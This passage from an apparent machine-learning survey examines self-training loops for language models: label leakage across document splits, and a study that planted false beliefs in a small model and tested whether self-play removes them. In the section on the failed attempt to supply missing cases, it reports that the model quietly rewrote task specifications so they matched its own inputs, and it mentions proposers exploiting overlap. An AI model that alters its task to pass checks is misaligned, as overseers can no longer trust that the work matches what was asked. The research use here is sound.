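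An example from Yue and colleagues shows how such an error can become a label. Given a passage about Steven Febey, an Australian rules footballer who played for Melbourne, the proposer asked which other Melbourne player had appeared in both the 1988 and 2000 grand finals. Its first search did not supply a name, so it chose Robert Harvey, who played for St Kilda, "based on historical knowledge". A second search did not correct the mistake. The error came from the model's memory, so two solvers built from that model could share it no matter how we divide the documents.

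The last gap arises when two documents state the same fact. A solver can learn a wrong answer from one and repeat it when scoring a question about the other.

The replay does limit how much these problems can have mattered in this bank, because its 0.4% and 0.1% figures already include any false agreement from pretraining or related documents that the auditor recognised. The limit may not hold for a collection with more repetition, such as news reports that copy one another, or for questions from a proposer that has learned to exploit the overlap.

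### Related documents in different groups

By default, 60% of the proposer's prompts in Dr. Zero are for multi-hop questions, which can draw on articles from both groups. The starting documents in Yue and colleagues' examples are also excerpts, some beginning mid-article. Chen and colleagues do not say whether excerpts from the same article stay in the same group.

Splitting data by identifier can be misleading because examples with different identifiers can have the same answer. In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that translates code from Oracle's database language to PostgreSQL's and stores its earlier experience in memory. Their split put each Oracle example in either the training set or the test set, and it passed its leakage tests. But 264 of the 367 test examples (72%) had the same PostgreSQL reference answer as a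 training example.

On those 264 examples, memory raised the agent's average similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.023. On the other 103, it raised the score by only 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. A program that copied the reference of the most similar training example scored 0.222 on the full test, higher than every version of the agent. When Grynets and colleagues rebuilt the split so that no reference appeared on both sides, the program's score dropped to 0.119.

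Copied text can also end up on both sides of a split by document. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, with about 1% of the documents held out for testing. For each held-out document, a program measured what share of its five-word sequences also appeared in the training data. For 51 of the 2,944 documents, the share was at least 90%. The causes included newspaper issues with two catalogue numbers and books that two libraries had scanned. Three rounds of checking returned 180 documents to the training data and brought the highest share below 50%. This method finds copies but would miss two articles that state the same fact in different words.

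### A test with clustered folds

A replay with folds built from clusters of related documents could measure this leakage:

1. For each question in the bank, record the starting document and every page that supports the label.
2. Link documents that share long passages or state the fact on which a label depends. A language model could propose the second kind of link, and people could check a sample.
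3. Assign each cluster of linked documents to one fold.
4. Train one set of solvers with the original document folds and another with the cluster folds, using the same number of questions for both, and have both sets answer the same bank.

If false agreement is lower with the cluster folds, the difference estimates the leakage between related documents.

The third step could put nearly everything in one cluster, as with Wikipedia's links. When Grynets and colleagues tried grouping their 1,833 examples by both reference answer and documentation section, 96% fell into a single group. Grouping by reference answer alone produced 664 groups, the largest with 51 examples, but left related sections on both sides of the split.

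Statisticians have a way to avoid such merging. Chiang, Kato and colleagues (2019), in *Multiway Cluster Robust Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, extend cross-fitting to observations that belong to two groups at once, such as the sales of one product in one market. They divide the products and the markets separately into parts. To evaluate one combination of a product part and a market part, they fit the model only on data in which both the product and the market come from other parts.

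The same idea could work for questions that draw on two clusters. We could divide the clusters at random into five folds and train a separate solver for each pair of folds, leaving out every question that uses either fold. Each question would then have a scorer that trained on neither of its clusters, and we wouldn't have to merge any clusters. This requires ten solvers, each of which can train on only about 36% of the two-cluster questions, since both clusters must lie in the remaining three folds. Questions that draw on three or four clusters would require more folds and more solvers.

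The bank would also need to be larger or more selective. At a rate of 0.4%, there are only about 12 false agreements in 3,000 cases, so an improvement would be hard to detect. A better bank would consist mainly of wrongly labelled questions that have a related document in the other fold.

Running the full loop with both kinds of folds would then show whether this leakage matters. If the cluster folds brought CrossFit's 3.0% and 3.7% close to the replay's figures, related documents would be the main source of the remaining false agreement. If they made little difference, shared pretraining or the proposer's adaptation would be a more likely source.

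## Planted errors: which false beliefs a loop can remove

The replay could not isolate errors that the starting model already had. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) avoided this problem by training known errors into a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and checking whether self-training removed them. They call each error a false belief, meaning only that the model tends to give the answer that a particular wrong rule would produce.

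### Two planted errors and two natural ones

The planted errors are misreadings of short task descriptions:

- The model reads "at most n" as "less than n". For the list 3, 7, 7, 9, it finds one value that is at most 7 instead of three.
- The model counts positions from zero. It gives 8 as the second smallest value of 3, 5, 8, when the right answer is 5.

The other two are mistakes about the programming language Python that the model made without any planting:

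- It rounds halves away from zero, so it expects 54.5 to become 55. Python rounds a half to the nearest even number, which is 54.
- It cuts off the fraction when it divides negative whole numbers. It therefore expects −7 // 2 to be −3 and the remainder, −7 % 2, to be −1. Python rounds down, which gives −4 and 1.

Chauhan and colleagues planted the misreadings by fine-tuning. Some training examples were questions with reasoning that stated the wrong rule, and others were programs that implemented it. Strong planting used 500 examples of each kind per error, and weak planting used 100. Afterwards the model counted from zero in 99% to 100% of its test answers. It misread "at most" in 92% after strong planting and 75% after weak planting. The natural errors were less frequent, at 61% for rounding and 41% for division.

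### The loop and its three gates

Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model receives 3,000 requests to write a task, about 30% of them on topics related to the errors under study. For the planted errors, it writes a one-sentence specification and a program that implements it for one input. For the Python errors, it writes only a program.
2. The loop assigns an answer key, and the source of this key differs between runs.
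3. The same model answers each task eight times. It sees the specification and the input but not the program, except in the Python tasks, where it has to predict what the program prints.
4. A filter keeps a task if between one and seven of the eight answers match the key. This range is the pass band.
5. The model trains on up to two matching solutions per task and starts the next round.

The procedure, called expert iteration, uses supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO, but the pass band excludes the questions that have no effect under GRPO.

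A task the model writes can directly correct an error only if it meets three conditions. First, the wrong rule must give a wrong answer on the task. Counting the values in 3, 9 that are at most 7 fails this condition, because the right and wrong rules both give 1. Second, the answer key must contain the true answer rather than the wrong rule's answer. Third, the solver must sometimes match the key, or the filter drops the task.

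Errors can also change without training on a task that reveals them. In one control run without such a task, the rounding error fell from 61% to 37%, but it hardly changed in a second run. The gates therefore describe what a direct correction requires, but do not predict when an error will disappear.

### What code execution can and cannot check

Running a program seems like an ideal way to get answer keys, since the interpreter computes the output without relying on the model's beliefs. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds a self-training loop on this principle. One model writes programs and inputs, Python computes the outputs, and the model learns to predict the output, to find an input that produces a given output, or to reconstruct the program from examples. This raised the combined mathematics and coding score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model by 10.2 points without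 using any outside questions.

In those output-prediction tasks, the solver is given the program, so the interpreter's result is correct by definition. If the solver is given a specification instead, the result is correct only if the program meets the specification. A model that treats "at most 7" as "less than 7" will write the wrong comparison into its program, and Python will compute the wrong count.

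This happened every time Chauhan and colleagues checked. They audited 1,302 "at most" tasks from three rounds, and the model's own program gave the "less than" count on all of them. The result is close to inevitable, because the planting examples included programs with this error. They also ran the loop with a key from the model as it was before planting. That model received the same specification, wrote its own program and ran it on the same input. The table shows how often the trained models counted correctly after three rounds, on test lists that contained the limit:

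| Planting and seed | Before the loop | Key from the model's own code | No "at most" tasks | Key from the model before planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, first seed | 3% | 0% | 2% | 58% |
| Strong, second seed | 3% | 1% | 2% | 28% |
| Weak, first seed | 5% | 2% | 4% | 23% |
| Weak, second seed | 5% | 3% | 4% | 29% |

The model never got above 3% with its own code as the key. With the earlier model's code as the key, it improved in all four runs, and the first reached 88% after six rounds.

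The share of answers that follow the wrong rule is a less reliable measure of correction, because it also falls when one wrong answer replaces another. In the weakly planted control runs, it fell from 75% to 61% and 71%, mostly because answers changed to other wrong numbers.

The same weakness appears outside training, in software testing. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five language models and asked the same models for tests. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code, in the same conversation, caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone. Neither the number of tests nor how much code they covered explained the difference. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*,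 kept the number of tests and the repair procedure fixed and changed one line of the prompt, so that the test writer received the specification as a checklist of rules. With this change, the resulting code was correct 38 percentage points more often.

Both results favour deriving the key from the specification rather than the code. But that would not have been enough against the planted error, because the model misreads the specification itself. Even if a checklist contained the words "at most 7", the model would still have to interpret them.

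### Why the zero-count error survived a correct key

The earlier model's key was also mostly right for the other planted error. In the first round of one strongly planted run, it was correct on 395 of 428 position tasks, but the filter admitted only one task. After six rounds, the model still counted from zero in 96% of its test answers.

The third gate explains why. If each response matches the key with probability p, the probability that a group of G responses contains both successes and failures is

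1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G,

a formula that Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, use to analyse GRPO. With eight responses it gives 99% for p = 0.5, 8% for p = 0.01 and less than 1% for p = 0.001. A model that gives the wrong rule's answer almost every time almost never produces the correct solution it would need to learn from.

The "at most" error was slightly less entrenched, so a few correctly keyed tasks passed the filter. In the first round of the same run, it admitted only 9 of about 380. Training on them made correct answers a little more common, so more tasks passed in the following rounds (38, then 76). In the other strongly planted run, the filter admitted 17 tasks in the first round, but the number stalled at about 25 and the correction was only half as large. The number of tasks admitted in the first round thus did not predict how quickly the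 error faded.

In one run, the zero-count error rate did fall, from 98–100% to 90%, after the model had trained on only eight position tasks, two of which had the wrong key. Admissions then rose to 42 and 133 per round, and the error rate dropped to 61%. A nearly identical run showed no such change over its four rounds, and Chauhan and colleagues do not know why the two differed.

### Getting past the pass band

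More elaborate reinforcement learning does not necessarily help when a model never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small model to find paths through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. Four training methods failed completely, including some that reward intermediate steps or varied answers. The model did learn the task when half of its training graphs had five branches of five nodes. Graphs with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to explore two branches and then answer.

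Partial credit is another option. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) first rewards programs for each test they pass and later only for passing all of them. The planted tasks can't use partial credit because each has a single number as its answer.

Xia and colleagues train a second model to write hints for questions that the solver always gets wrong. The hint writer is given a failed attempt and a reference solution, and is rewarded more for hints that lead to solutions the solver could also have found without them. Compared with plain GRPO, this raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 21.9% to 24.6% for one model and from 41.1% to 44.2% for another. In a loop without true answers, the hint would have to be based on the pseudo-label, and a hint towards a wrong label would help the solver learn the error.

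A model can learn from a teacher's worked solutions without first solving the problem itself. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined 22 competition problems that Qwen3-8B had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Training on solutions from a stronger model improved 8 to 11 of them. Three forms of self-training improved none to two, including one that used the true answers to select the model's solutions. On the ten problems that Qwen3-8B had never solved, the comparison was inconclusive. The model from before the errors were planted is also a teacher, but it supplies only the answer, so it can help only on problems that the solver sometimes solves by itself.

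### Natural errors about Python

Execution worked well on the errors it can judge. The table gives the share of test answers that still followed the wrong rule after three rounds, for the two seeds:

| Answer key | Rounding | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61%, 62% | 41%, 42% |
| Output of the executed program | 4%, 4% | 10%, 6% |
| Output the model stated, if execution agreed | 16%, 19% | 5%, 17% |
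| Output the model stated, unchecked | 67%, 42% | 36%, 23% |
| Executed program, without revealing tasks | 37%, 56% | 33%, 39% |

All three conditions held here: the model wrote revealing programs, the interpreter gave the true output, and the solver was right often enough to pass the filter. In the first round, the filter kept 33 of 60 revealing rounding tasks (55%) and 92 of 128 division tasks (72%), compared with about 2% of the "at most" tasks in the strongly planted run. The number of revealing tasks fell as training continued, to 20 for rounding and 24 for division by the third round.

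The unchecked key did not consistently entrench the errors. In the first round, the model's stated outputs for its rounding tasks were correct 22 times, matched the wrong rule 14 times and were wrong in other ways 24 times. The key therefore contained some corrective information, whereas the model's own code gave the wrong count on every audited "at most" task.

### Corrections that put a new rule in place of the old one

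A model may learn to count the limit itself without learning what "at most" means. For the list 3, 7, 7, 9 and the limit 7, the corrected model correctly answers 3. For the list 3, 9 and the same limit, the model gave the right answer, 1, even under the old misreading, but after the correction it increasingly answers 2.

Chauhan and colleagues measured this on 50 test lists that did not contain the limit. Over three rounds, the share of answers that were too high rose from 7% to 38% in one strongly planted run and from 6% to 24% in the other. In the weakly planted runs, it rose from 1% to 24% in one and from 1% to 18% in the other. It never exceeded 7% with the other two keys, so the rise accompanied the correction.

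The model's errors came from including the nearest value above the limit when the limit itself was missing from the list. In the first strongly planted run, 78% of answers were too high when the next value in the list was one above the limit, and 31% when it was two above. In the list 3, 9, for example, the 9 is one above a limit of 8 and two above a limit of 7. No answer was too high when the list had no value above the limit, so the model had not simply learned to add one.

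The training data could not rule this out. Consider two rules:

- Count every value up to and including the limit.
- Count every value up to the nearest one that is equal to or above the limit.

Both give 3 for the list 3, 7, 7, 9. They differ only when the limit is absent from the list, and the loop produced just 4 such tasks out of 10,924.

The filter may have contributed, because it checks only the final answer. One solution that passed listed 7, 1, 13 and 7 as the four values "below 9". The count was correct, but 13 is not below 9. Of the 840 training solutions that a program could parse, 95 listed a value above the limit, and the share was higher in the first round (18 of 69). The planted examples may also be responsible, since all the "at most" examples among them had the limit in the list. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

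In the run that continued for six rounds, accuracy on lists containing the limit rose from 3% to 88%, but correct greedy answers on the 50 lists without it fell from 37 to 23. A test made up only of revealing items would not have shown this decline.

The Python corrections had similar but less consistent side effects. After training with execution, the model often gave the divisor instead of zero as the remainder when a negative number divided exactly, for example 9 for −90 % 9. This error rose from 10% of answers to roughly a third. It also rose to 19% in one control run, so the corrective tasks cannot be its only cause. In one of two seeds, the model began rounding some halves towards zero, which is right for 54.5 but wrong for 55.5.

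### The failed attempt to supply the missing cases

Training on lists without the limit might prevent the new error. Chauhan and colleagues tried to get such lists by asking the model for tasks in which the list does not contain the limit. Over two runs, the model wrote 2,061 tasks with an input that a program could check, and the list contained the limit in all of them.

The model had often moved the request into the specification. It sometimes added a condition that its own input violated, such as "assuming no value is exactly n", and sometimes changed the definition, for example by saying that "the cap value itself does not count". Even a key from an independent model fails to catch the second change, because if the specification excludes the limit, a correct implementation returns the "less than" count, which agrees with the misreading.

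The researchers did not notice this during training. They had identified the desired tasks by checking whether programs from the planted and earlier models gave the same answer. The two readings agree when the limit is absent, but also when the specification has changed. One run therefore trained on 54 to 88 tasks per round that rewarded the "less than" count. A program that checked whether the limit was in the list would have caught the mistake.

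Before the planting, the model wrote the requested kind of list, one without the limit, in 46 of 170 cases (27%), so the planting caused the complete absence of such lists afterward. But the earlier model also changed the specification, by adding a condition or altering the definition, in 67 of the 124 tasks where the limit was present. Neither training run tested the intended remedy, because neither contained any lists without the limit.

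### Limits of the planted-error study

The study used one small model. Rounds with planted errors trained on only 76 to 466 solutions, and most runs lasted three rounds. Each setting had two seeds, and results differed widely between them (58% and 28% for the strongly planted runs). The main result had the same direction in all four runs, which is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

The planted errors were also more uniform than natural ones are likely to be. Every program that taught zero-counting used the same line of code, and every "at most" example included the limit. Some of the missing variety in the generated tasks therefore comes from how the errors were planted.

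The successful key came from a model known not to have the planted errors. In practice, no one knows in advance which model lacks a given error, and other models often share it. Even the earlier model counted from zero in 5% to 8% of the position tasks in the strongly planted runs and 26% to 34% in the weakly planted ones. The 23% to 58% is therefore best read as an upper limit on what an independent key can achieve in this loop.

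### Implications for filters, verifiers and splits

Chauhan and colleagues did not test the methods from the earlier sections, so applying the three gates to them is an inference.

Filters based on repeated sampling should fail at the second gate. If a misreading appears in 92% of a model's answers, it would win both votes in Chen and colleagues' multi-sample verification with probability 0.96. The filter would then replace a correct label with the wrong one.

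A verifier that does not share the model's error can supply a correct label, but the label may still have no effect. If each response has a 0.1% chance of matching it, Dr. Zero's expected difficulty reward for the question is about 0.005, which does little to train the proposer to write similar questions. The solver would usually learn nothing from the question either. Correcting firmly held errors would therefore require hints or worked solutions as well as a verifier. Results on software tests suggest that hiding the solver's response from a verifier that writes code may also help, whereas Liao and colleagues let their verifier use the response as a hint.

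Splitting documents would not help either. A misreading of "at most" is present before the first round, so both of CrossFit's auxiliary solvers would have it.

Replacement rules also cause problems for audits. The audit of Dr. Zero covered only questions the proposer had written. If a proposer never writes questions on which a new rule fails, false agreement on its questions can fall while the model gets worse at the cases the proposer leaves out. Finding such errors requires test questions from outside the loop, including ones the model answered correctly before training.
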